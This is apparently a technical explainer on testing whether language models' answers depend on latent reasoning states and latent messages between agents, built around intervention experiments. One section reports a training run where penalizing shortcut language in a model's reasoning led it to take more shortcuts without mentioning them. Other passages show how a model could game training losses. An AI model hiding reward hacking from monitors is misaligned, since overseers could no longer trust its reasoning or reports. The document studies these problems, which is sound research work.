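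A step can also be unnecessary without being unfaithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses KL divergence to separate the two properties. A step is less faithful the more it depends on earlier information outside the statements that support it, and it is efficient if it lies on a path to the answer. Suppose a model calculates the weight of the boxes from numbers in the problem, then never uses the result. The calculation is faithful but inefficient, and deleting it wouldn't change the answer.

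## Does the answer depend on latent reasoning states and messages?

An experimenter can test a written reasoning step by changing a number in it, such as "102" to "112", and running the model again. A latent reasoning step has no written number to change because it is a vector, with 768 values in GPT-2 and 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B, two small models that researchers often use to study latent reasoning.

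### How Coconut and CODI replace written steps

Coconut trains a model to write out its reasoning, then gradually replaces the written steps with latent states. In the problem about 17 boxes of 6 with 4 broken items, the model first learns to write "17 × 6 = 102", then "102 − 4 = 98", then the answer. In the next stage of training, a latent state replaces the first calculation, and later another replaces the second. The latent states have no targets of their own, so training shapes them only through their effect on the text that follows.

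CODI trains one model in two modes at once. The model writes out the steps in teacher mode, and produces a fixed number of latent states and then the answer in student mode. Training also pushes the student's hidden states just before the answer toward the teacher's, so that the latent steps have the same effect as the written ones.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) explains that the two kinds of model work in nearly the same way once trained. A special token starts the latent reasoning, and the model feeds its last hidden state back in, usually six times in these experiments. Another special token then prompts it to answer. CODI passes each state through a small extra network before feeding it back in. The question stays in the context throughout, as it does with written reasoning.

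### Why matching the written version is not enough

The text-latent gap compares the model's answers after written and latent reasoning on the same problem, so only the form of the reasoning changes. Suppose the model gives "98" a probability of 0.99 after written steps and 0.98 after latent ones. This small gap doesn't show that the answer depends on the latent states, because the model might also give "98" a probability of 0.98 after latent states from an unrelated problem about train timetables.

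To test whether the answer depends on the latent states, an experimenter has to keep the question fixed, alter the states and measure how the output changes. Experimenters usually set the states to zero, replace them with random noise, shuffle them so each question gets another question's states, or swap in states from an edited version of the same question. Shuffling is a mismatched control, like the randomization test that Teng ran on GRIP.

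Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, show that latent states can resemble a good representation but have little effect on a model's answers. They trained five versions of a model that answers questions about images, pushing its latent states to match a representation of the relevant part of the image. Versions with a closer match had lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.94), but two similarly trained versions account for nearly all of this correlation, and the trend reverses among the other three. More importantly, zeroing the states, adding noise to them or replacing them with another image's states changed accuracy by at most about four points. Training had changed the rest of the model, which mostly answered without using the latent states.

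Patterns in the states can also mislead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns earlier researchers took as signs of latent reasoning also appear in models that don't feed their states back, and even in untrained models.

### Answers that survive without latent states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short by inserting its end token early, then checked whether the answer changed. They used two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, and a set of school arithmetic problems. On the logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI models rarely needed any latent states to reach their usual answers, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it.

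This is surprising because latent reasoning seemed to help on ProsQA. GPT-2 scored 98.0% with Coconut and 76.0% when trained to answer immediately. But only the Coconut model had been trained on written solutions. To separate the two effects, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning. On the logic puzzles, Coconut models did equally well with and without latent reasoning, and CODI models' scores differed by at most 0.4 points. The original advantage therefore probably came from the training, not from the latent steps at the time of answering.

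The arithmetic problems did require latent states, and some of these states were readable. One problem asks how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers listed the words and numbers closest to each latent state, they found 30, 40 and 70 in the expected order. They could recover a complete correct solution this way for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model.

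### Removing and restoring single steps

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, zeroed one of six latent states at a time. On GSM8K arithmetic problems, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more for several models. On questions about common sense, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. They also used KL divergence to measure how far the effect of a change travels:

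influence(*t* → *s*) = average KL( p_s ‖ p_s with state *t* set to zero ).

Here p_s is the model's distribution when it has to answer right after step *s*, and the average runs over the tokens of the correct answer, supplied by teacher forcing. Each step of written reasoning mainly influenced the next one, while the influence of a latent step often skipped the steps right after it and appeared later, so checking only the next step could miss it.

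As with written steps, a low score may only mean that the step is replaceable. Zeroing a state shows only that removing it disrupts the model. To learn what the state contributes, an experimenter can corrupt the input and then restore the state to its original value.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) did this with a small CODI model and a two-step calculation. The model receives three numbers, multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third number and adds 1 again. It keeps only the remainder after division by 50. With 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value is 22 and the second step gives 89, so the answer is 39.

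They changed the second number, which made the answer wrong, then copied in hidden states from the run with the correct number. Copying the state at the token that starts latent reasoning restored up to 100% of the answers. Copying the first latent state restored about 80% and the second about 70%, but later ones restored none. When they changed the third number instead, restoring the latent states never helped, while restoring the state at the answer position fixed every answer. The latent states evidently carried the 22, while the 4 passed directly from the question to the answer. Changing only the last number would therefore have led an experimenter to conclude that the latent states had no effect.

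### Accuracy rises while responsiveness falls

Jin, Yang and Wang, in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed models through training to see when the answer stops depending on the reasoning. In 405 of the 500 ProsQA test puzzles, they were able to change one sentence so that the other of the two possible answers became correct. For example, if a puzzle asks whether Max is a lempus or a rompus, "Every yumpus is a lempus" might become "Every yumpus is a rompus". A search program confirmed that the new answer followed from the edited statements and the old one no longer did.

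Their main measure, counterfactual responsiveness, is how often the model switches to the new correct answer after the edit, counting only puzzles it answered correctly before the edit. The table shows the results for GPT-2 trained with Coconut. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last column shows how often the answer changed when noise replaced all the latent states.

| Epoch | Latent states | Accuracy (%) | Responsiveness (%) | Answers changed by noise (%) |
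|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 67.9 | 72 | 10.1 |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5 | 68 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7 | 38 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6 | 28 | 3.8 |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5 | 17 | 0.0 |

By epoch 48, the model was almost always right on the original puzzles but usually kept its old answer after the edit. Two more training runs, which stopped at epoch 25, showed the same decline. The latent states also seemed to have little effect on the answers. Exchanging states between the original and edited versions of each puzzle changed only 2 of 2,430 answers.

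To test whether the edits simply confused the model, a control used other one-sentence edits that left the answer the same, which was possible for 345 of the puzzles. Between epochs 15 and 48, accuracy after these edits rose from 79.4% to 96.8%, while accuracy after answer-changing edits fell from 62.6% to 20.9%. The model therefore had no general trouble with edited puzzles, although a model that ignored all edits would also do well when the answer stayed the same. Another GPT-2 model, which had learned to answer immediately, got 80.2% of the original puzzles right with a responsiveness of only 0.3%. It must have relied on some regularity in the puzzles that the edits did not change.

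Responsiveness dropped most sharply when training replaced the third written step with a latent state. Keeping the model at two latent states for six more epochs delayed the drop by the same amount, so the replacement itself seems to have caused it. Jin and colleagues gave each latent state a target, the first token of the concept in the step it replaced. This raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30% without lowering accuracy, but a model that writes out its steps reaches 73%. They tested this change only on GPT-2 and ProsQA. CODI models responded weakly to the edits from their earliest checkpoints, so their responsiveness could not fall much.

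Dependence on latent states doesn't always decline. Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model on GSM8K problems with open answers and another on the same problems with two answer options each. They then replaced each problem's latent states with those of another problem.

| Format | Answers changed, first checkpoint (%) | Answers changed, last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 88.7 | 93.2 |
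| Two options | 33.3 | 11.3 |

The levels aren't directly comparable, because a model that chose at random between two options would keep its old answer half the time. Random guessing doesn't explain why the figures moved in opposite directions, though. A plausible reason is that the model can learn to rule out an unlikely option without doing the calculation, while an open question requires the number itself. But the two models were trained separately and the wrong options may contain cues, so the answer format may not be the only cause.

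Zeroing the latent states in the two-option model also corrected 18.0% of its wrong answers. With two options, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so this figure is simply the share of wrong answers that changed.

### Messages that the receiver does or does not need

The same interventions apply to latent messages between agents. In LatentMAS, several copies of a model run in sequence, and each one prepends the previous one's KV cache to its own. The LatentMAS paper credits the system's gains to the "latent thoughts" in these caches.

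Zhang and Emu split the change in accuracy into two parts: the effect of receiving a message made for another question, and the additional effect of receiving the right one. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, messages raised accuracy by 15.00 points. Of these, 8.33 points remained when the message came from another problem. On GSM8K, the total effect was close to zero, but it concealed two opposite effects:

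−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17.

Receiving a message at all cost the model about six points, and the right content recovered about five.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) added cases where the receiver can't answer without the message. The sender sees four invented pairs of names and signal words, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver sees only a question containing one signal word and has to pick its owner from four options. The names are random strings, so the receiver can't know the answer from training.

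They ran this test on LatentMAS, KVComm and C2C, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver in each. KVComm passes on only some layers of the cache, here 11 of 36. C2C uses a trained network to convert one model's cache into a form another model can read. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs of 500 questions.

| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
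| The pairs as text | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| The matching cache | 100.0 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
| A cache with irrelevant pairs | 24.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| Another question's cache | 11.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| A zeroed cache | 1.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

LatentMAS delivered the sender's information perfectly. The effect was somewhat smaller with Mistral-Nemo-12B, which answered about 85% of questions correctly with the matching cache. When Qwen3-8B received another question's cache, its accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing because it used the wrong pairs, and about 64% of its outputs matched the other question's answer. The cache with irrelevant pairs is therefore a fairer baseline for LatentMAS than another question's cache.

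KVComm delivered a little of the information, and C2C delivered none that the test could detect. Comparing C2C's matching cache with a zeroed one would have suggested a benefit of 17 points, but any well-formed cache gave nearly the same benefit. Cheng and colleagues tested only C2C's released configuration and don't claim that its published gains are false.

They then ran LatentMAS on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole problem. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was 93.68% whether the receiver got the matching cache or another question's. Across seven combinations of benchmark and Qwen3 model, they showed statistically that the effect of the matching cache was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain LatentMAS's developers report over a text-based version. The only clear benefit was 1.52 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Zhang and Emu found a benefit of 5.17 points for the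 same model and benchmark, but they used only 100 problems.

The message on GSM8K was probably redundant because the receiver could solve the problem itself, just as a model can name the capital of Germany without the article. The test with invented pairs rules out another explanation for LatentMAS, that the caches carry nothing the receiver can read, since the same kind of cache let the same receiver answer every question. Matching the cache to the question also had no effect in C2C, but redundancy can't explain that result because the receiver needed the message in that test.

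### Are latent states the causal path by construction?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that their Ouro models use latent states by design. The models normally run the same stack of layers four times before predicting a token, and each later pass takes the previous pass's hidden states as input. The sequence of states is therefore "the causal path to the answer", whereas a model can ignore a written chain of thought.

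Zhu and colleagues say they can't manipulate this process, so they check whether the answer changes from one pass to the next. They gave a model 1,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora and asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. The answers after the second and fourth passes agreed for only 361 pairs. They conclude that the later passes revise the answer and don't just rationalize an earlier choice.

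The argument is correct in a narrow sense, because nothing reaches the output without going through the last pass. But the same is true of the layers in any transformer, including one that guesses its answer from the length of the question. The model could also form its answer in the first pass and barely change it in the other three.

The disagreement between passes is also weak evidence. With two possible labels, two coin flips would agree about half the time, so 36% agreement is below chance. This is possibly because the model's default answer changes between passes, for example from mostly "same" to mostly "different", regardless of the question.

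Other researchers have since manipulated Ouro's states. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) uses questions that require two steps of retrieval, with four possible answers. It intervenes on queries, the vectors that attention compares with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much weight each token gets. Copying the query at the last position from the third pass into the first recovered 89.8% of the targeted answers in the smaller Ouro model. A query from another question recovered 23.7%, about what guessing would give. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) also redirected attention in Ouro, and the model gave the answer predicted by the new attention pattern in 182 of 256 cases. The later passes can therefore carry question-specific information that affects the answer.

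How much latent reasoning states contribute depends on the task. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), Ouro answered GSM8K problems without writing out any reasoning and got 6.5% right after one pass, 20.0% after two, 22.5% after three and 23.0% after four. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that most of the eight looped models it examined usually settled on the next token in the first or second pass.

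A design can force the answer to depend on latent states by giving the model no other information when it answers. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes a model that must answer questions about images from its latent states alone. Replacing those states with ones from a matched example cut accuracy from 81.2% to 14.0%, and replacing them with noise cut it to 35.6%. When the model could also use the original image and text, accuracy with noise rose to 44.5%. The paper notes that the first result follows from the design and doesn't by itself show that the states hold reasoning about the image. Coconut and CODI can still use the question when they answer, so their designs don't guarantee even that the answer depends on the latent states.

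### Replacements unlike anything the model normally receives

A model may fail after an intervention because the new vector is unusual, not because the old one was useful. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) changed a model's latent state on problems it had solved with latent reasoning. Setting the state to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Skipping the latent step lowered accuracy by only 19.0 points, so the zero vector itself probably caused much of the damage. A random vector of the same length lowered accuracy by 9.5 points. The paper concludes that the latent step is important, but the model still solved more than 90% of the problems with a vector that contained no information about them.

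Cheng and colleagues got equally divergent results on medical examination questions. Qwen3-8B scored 75.2% with the matching cache and 74.8% with a cache from another question. Zeroing the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points. With a random cache that had the same mean and spread as the real one, the model gave no correct answers in 2,500 attempts. Testing only random caches would therefore suggest that the message was essential.

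Li and colleagues compared six replacements for latent steps, including zeros, average states and several kinds of noise. The same steps tended to matter most with all six, but weaker replacements changed fewer answers. The ranking of steps therefore seems more reliable than the absolute size of an effect. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that replacing a step with zeros can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

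Replacing latent states with states from another question avoids unnatural vectors, but it can still create an unnatural combination, such as a question about boxes paired with reasoning about trains. *LatBridge* (2026) reduces this problem for messages between models by using replacements of the same length from a problem in the same subject and rescaling their vectors to match the originals.

An even smaller change is to edit one fact and use the states from the edited version. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), changing one fact known only to the sender moved the receiver's probability for the target answer by 13.8 points. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tests reasoning about connections in a graph by rewiring the graph so that a different answer becomes correct, then copying a latent state from the rewired version into the original run. In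 one type of latent reasoning model, this redirected answers to the one correct for the rewired graph. Disruption from an unfamiliar vector would be unlikely to produce that particular answer. The effect was less clear in a model that reasoned entirely in latent states.

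## Why keep the measure out of training, and what does that cost?

A read-only probe changes the model's input and reads the output probabilities. It doesn't overwrite activations (the values the model computes internally), update weights or contribute to any training reward, so activations differ between runs only because the inputs do. Replacing a document with an edited version is read-only, and so is supplying another question's soft tokens, since they enter the model as input. Zeroing a latent state or copying one in from another run is not read-only, because it overwrites activations. Blocking attention to written reasoning and unlearning a reasoning step aren't read-only either.

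An experimenter can run any of these tests on a copy of the model, so even an intrusive test needn't affect the model people use. Whether anyone can trust the result depends more on what developers do with it. They can only report it, use it to choose between versions of a model, or train the model to score better.

### Reporting, choosing and training

If developers only report the divergence, it doesn't influence the model, so a good value can't result from anyone aiming for it. The measure gradually loses this independence if developers use the report to adjust the next training run and then measure again on the same questions. After several rounds, they are effectively choosing the model that scores best.

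Developers who use the measure to choose between checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) will tend to underestimate the chosen checkpoint's text-latent gap. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true gap of 0.100 nats, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.010. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.081 on average, although no checkpoint is better than the others. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new questions removes this bias.

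New questions don't help if a checkpoint has a small gap for a bad reason. A model that ignores documents in both forms has a gap of zero on any question, so choosing checkpoints by the gap alone would favor it. Still, the measure's influence is limited, because picking one of 20 checkpoints passes at most log₂ 20 (about 4.3) bits of information from the measure to the model.

Using the measure as a loss influences the model far more than using it to choose among 20 checkpoints, because a loss adjusts the weights at every training step, often thousands of times. If the measure can improve without the model using evidence better, training is much more likely than checkpoint selection to produce that result. A good value on similar data then mostly indicates that the optimization worked.

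### Compressors that learn from the gap

Many soft compressors learn by minimizing a text-latent gap. Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, define an ideal compressor as one that preserves the model's output distribution for any prompt. They fine-tune a model on questions with the full text and freeze it as the teacher. The compressor and the model that reads its vectors, together called the student, then learn by minimizing

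L = Σ_i KL( p_teacher(next token | text, question, first *i* − 1 answer tokens) ‖ p_student(next token | vectors, question, the same tokens) ).

The training loss is the teacher-forced divergence over a whole answer, with no other term. Developers who report a small average KL on similar questions are therefore partly restating the training objective. A small KL still shows that the student's outputs match the teacher's on questions it hasn't seen, but it is weaker evidence that the vectors carry the content of the documents. The student could also have lowered the KL by learning what answers such questions usually have, such as a year for "when" questions or "no" for a certain kind of yes/no question. A mismatched control would test for this.

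Feldman and Artzi train on three of their six short-text datasets and use the other three only for testing. To correct for questions that the teacher can answer without any text, they calculate the student's share of the possible improvement, much as Xia does. But the score without text comes from the teacher, so any improvement in the student's guessing during its own training would be counted as a benefit of the vectors. Running the student without vectors would help separate better guessing from use of the vectors.

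The frozen teacher also prevents the worst solution. If one model supplied both p_E and p_Z while it was still learning, it could close the gap between them by ignoring the document. Zou and colleagues' second loss, on the full text, guards against the same thing.

A small gap can also be undesirable. Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, point out that a student that imitates a full-context teacher also copies its mistakes. In one of their examples, the retrieved documents contain the right answer, but the teacher gives a wrong one and the student repeats the teacher's answer. The student's gap is small there, while a student that answered correctly would have a large gap.

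The student therefore imitates the teacher only on training questions the teacher answers correctly. On the others, the student generates several answers, and reinforcement learning rewards those that contain the correct one. With documents compressed 16 to 1, the resulting model was more accurate than the full-text model on all five datasets, by more than two points on average. The full-text model had no such training, though, so some of the improvement may come from practice on these datasets rather than from the compression method. Rewarding correct answers also doesn't ensure that the model takes them from the documents.

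### Interlat: training on both comparisons

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* goes further and trains on evidence dependence as well. In its system, Interlat, one model makes a plan and another, the actor, carries it out in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A typical chore is to find two newspapers and put them in an armchair within 20 steps. The planner's last-layer hidden states pass through a small adapter into the actor's input. The actor's loss is

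L = L_task + λ_S L_sep + λ_A L_align.

L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct actions, and the λs are weights. The other two terms use the message H for the current task, a message H̃ from a different task, and the same plan written as text, P:

L_sep = −average JS( p(next token | H), p(next token | H̃) )

L_align = β × average KL( p(next token | H) ‖ p(next token | P) ) + α × average (1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of logits).

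The separation term, L_sep, rewards the actor for giving different outputs when it gets a mismatched message. The alignment term, L_align, penalizes a text-latent gap.

The paper adds the alignment term because the actor could otherwise increase the separation by giving probability to unusual tokens that don't help with the task. In an invented example, the actor gives "go" a probability of 0.90 and "take" 0.10 with either message, so JS is zero. It then learns to give the symbol "§" a probability of 0.30 whenever the message matches, leaving 0.63 for "go" and 0.07 for "take". JS rises to 0.117 nats, although "go" is still nine times as likely as "take". If the written plan gives "§" a probability of only 0.0001 and splits the rest nine to one between "go" and "take", the KL in the alignment term is about 2.15 nats, which outweighs the gain in JS unless separation is weighted much more heavily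 than alignment.

The alignment term covers only matched messages, so an actor could still game the losses in another way. It could output perfect actions with the right message and nonsense with the wrong one. JS would then be close to its maximum, and the other two losses would be low. The actor would have to detect whether the message fits the task, but it wouldn't need the plan inside the message.

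The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B completed its tasks under different conditions. The second and third rows show results for models trained without one of the terms. In the next three, the fully trained actor receives a different message or none.

| Condition | Seen tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, matching message | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Trained without the separation term | 58.8 | 60.7 |
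| Trained without the alignment term | 56.9 | 54.0 |
| Another task's message | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Random vectors with the message's mean and covariance | 65.7 | 64.9 |
| No message | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| Separate model trained without plans | 65.7 | 62.7 |

Both terms seem to help, although on unseen tasks the results without the separation term varied by 5.5 points between runs, more than they differed from the results with full training. According to the paper, an actor trained without this term learns to ignore messages, but the success rates alone don't establish that. Giving that actor a message from another task would test the claim directly.

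The fully trained actor did 9.0 points better with the right message than with another task's message on seen tasks, and 3.5 points better on unseen ones. Training had explicitly pushed the two conditions apart, so some of this gap could come from a learned reaction to mismatches, which makes it weaker evidence than usual that the content matters. The actor evidently didn't learn to produce nonsense when given a mismatched message, since it did about as well with another task's message as with no message.

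The last two rows suggest further caution. On seen tasks, the actor without a message did worse than a model that had never received one, which is the problem Oh and colleagues warn about. Compared with that model, communication added 4.8 points on seen tasks and 2.7 on unseen ones. On unseen tasks, random vectors with the same mean as the real message did almost as well as the message itself. That mean may reveal what kind of task it is, but the order and detail of the message seem to have added little there.

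The paper's plot of the separation loss doesn't match its formula. The curve stays near 0.69 for about 2,000 training steps and then drops sharply. The paper interprets the flat stretch as no separation between matched and mismatched messages. But identical distributions have a JS of 0, so by the formula the loss should start at 0 and fall toward −0.69. If the plot showed JS itself, 0.69 would mean complete separation, the opposite of the paper's interpretation.

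The plot likely shows ln 2 − JS, which falls from 0.69 when the distributions are identical to 0 when they don't overlap. Adding the constant ln 2 to the loss doesn't affect training. The lowest possible average log loss for guessing which of two equally likely distributions a token came from is also ln 2 − JS, so a classifier trained to tell the messages apart would produce a similar curve. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

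A later stage of Interlat trains a planner to write shorter messages, and its loss has a blind spot. It compares the actor's outputs under the short and full messages, weighting each position by

w = max(0, entropy without a message − entropy with the full message),

so only positions where the message makes the actor more certain count. Suppose the actor gives "sofa" 0.95 and "table" 0.05 without a message, and the full message reverses these. The message has completely changed the actor's mind, with a KL of 2.65 nats between the two conditions, but the entropy is the same and the weight is zero. The ordinary task loss may still teach the correct action. Removing the weighted comparison lowered success from 68.1% to 64.8% on seen tasks, so it was useful despite the blind spot. A separate probe should nevertheless give these reversals full weight, because they are the clearest cases of evidence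 overriding a default answer.

### Penalizing the signal that a monitor reads

Google accidentally trained on a different kind of monitored signal, a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts in the model's work also applied to its reasoning text. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as the table of expected outputs that Jia and colleagues' code-repair model wrote.

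According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the first figure could be. Suppose the model initially took 100 shortcuts in a given period, 11 of them silently. A 26% rise would bring the total to 126, about 46 silent and 80 open. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement, although silent shortcuts had quadrupled and open ones had fallen by only about 10%.

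In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, the amount of shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the change. But the evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The parallel with divergence measures is imperfect. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut and otherwise behave the same, but it can lower the text-latent gap only by changing its output probabilities. With a divergence loss, the model matching only what the loss covers is a bigger danger than the model hiding something. If the loss covers just the first answer token, for example, the model can match "New" perfectly while still splitting its probability between "New York" and "New Delhi". One can also train for better reasoning without scoring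 what the model writes, as Jia and colleagues did by changing which connections the model learns from.

### The costs of a read-only probe

A read-only probe does not fix the faults it finds. If it shows that a compressor drops the word "not", the compressor will keep dropping it until someone retrains it or supplies the affected documents as text.

The probe also needs the original text, which compression was supposed to make unnecessary. In the earlier example of a 1,600-token passage compressed to 100 soft tokens, checking every request makes the reader process 1,700 tokens for the passage instead of 100, which is more than it would process without compression. Checking one request in 100 adds only 16 tokens per request on average, but can easily miss a rare failure. The provider also has to keep the original text until the check, which may be a problem if the text is a medical record.

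Outsiders also can't run the probe on a model that doesn't reveal its output probabilities. This matters most for systems like Interlat, whose developers acknowledge that it is harder to debug and monitor because people can't read latent messages. Users may therefore have few other ways to check it.

The probe doesn't explain what happens inside the model. It can't show which layer misread a vector, or even whether the model misread the vector or the information was lost. To do that, *KVDiagnosis* had to change the model's attention. A read-only probe can identify which questions need such an investigation, and experimenters can then carry it out on a copy of the model.

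### Training on evidence use, with separate tests

The best argument for training on these measures is that ordinary training can make evidence use worse. Xu and colleagues studied distillation in which a small student model writes an answer and a larger teacher, reading the same document, supplies next-token probabilities at each position. Training reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. The questions were about scientific papers, and the researchers edited each paper to support a different answer. The table shows results for a student with 4 billion parameters.

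| Training | Correct, original paper (%) | Correct, edited paper (%) | Bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Standard distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Distillation with edited papers added | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 |
| The same, with the paired loss | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Standard distillation, teacher shown the key passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 |

Bypass is the share of originally correct answers that the student kept after the edit. Standard distillation made the student better on the original papers and worse on the edited ones. The set of originally correct answers differs between models, but that doesn't explain the rise in bypass, because answers that were correct and stayed the same after the edit also rose from about 10% to 19% of all questions.

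Distillation seems to have strengthened answers that the student already preferred. Bypass rose from 29% to 49% in the quarter of questions where the student, before distillation and without seeing the paper, most strongly favored the original answer. It rose only from 12% to 17% in the quarter where the student favored that answer least.

Xu and colleagues prove that training with one document per question can't distinguish a model that uses the document from one that has linked the answer to the question. If the factory question always comes with the history that names Lyon, a model that always answers "Lyon" can have the same training loss as one that reads the history. The same argument applies to a compressor trained with one document per question. Testing on new questions can reveal pure memorization, but not a guess that happens to agree with the document.

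Pairing the question with two documents removes the ambiguity. If one history names Lyon and the other Milan, the best that a model can do from the question alone is to give each city a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of ln 2. The researchers therefore train on both documents and add a loss that compares the two answers directly:

L_pair = max(0, m − s(Lyon | Lyon history) + s(Milan | Lyon history)) + max(0, m − s(Milan | Milan history) + s(Lyon | Milan history)).

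Here *s* is the average log-probability per token of an answer, and *m* is the required lead, set to 0.20. The loss is zero only when each history gives its own answer a lead of at least *m*.

Adding edited papers without the paired loss reduced bypass by 8.6 points but didn't improve accuracy on those papers. The student gave the original answer less often, but it didn't give the new one more often, so one measure isn't enough. Adding the paired loss raised accuracy on edited papers by 4.2 points. Across two datasets and two sizes of student, the full method recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy on edited papers that standard distillation had lost, and kept 80% to 85% of the accuracy that standard distillation had gained on the original papers. But the 4-billion-parameter student still used the evidence less than it had before distillation.

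When training includes edited papers, a test on similar edits is less independent, so separating training and test data matters more. Xu and colleagues used different source papers for training and testing, and reviewed the test pairs by hand before running any model. They chose checkpoints by accuracy on a development set, considering only those whose response to edited evidence met a minimum set before the final test. In the test, the student wrote its own answers, whereas the paired loss only scores two supplied answers.

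The test edits, such as replacing a number or reversing a comparison, still came from the same procedure as the training edits, so a model could learn to handle them without using evidence better in general. Deleting the evidence is a more independent check, because the paired training never rewarded the student for declining to answer. With the evidence deleted, the student correctly declined in 22.0% of cases before distillation, 14.4% after standard distillation and 19.1% after the paired method, so the paired method's advantage over standard distillation extended to a different kind of change. A similar check for a system that trains on latent context could use documents, edits and a divergence measure that were all absent from training, along with mismatched vectors and a run with no evidence.

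The method in the last row of the table achieved more without training on evidence response. The researchers showed the teacher the passage that determined the answer, while the student still had to find it in the paper. The student improved on both original and edited papers, and bypass fell below its level before distillation. This method requires someone to mark the key passage in every training document, but it keeps edited papers and the bypass measure out of training, so both can still serve as independent tests.
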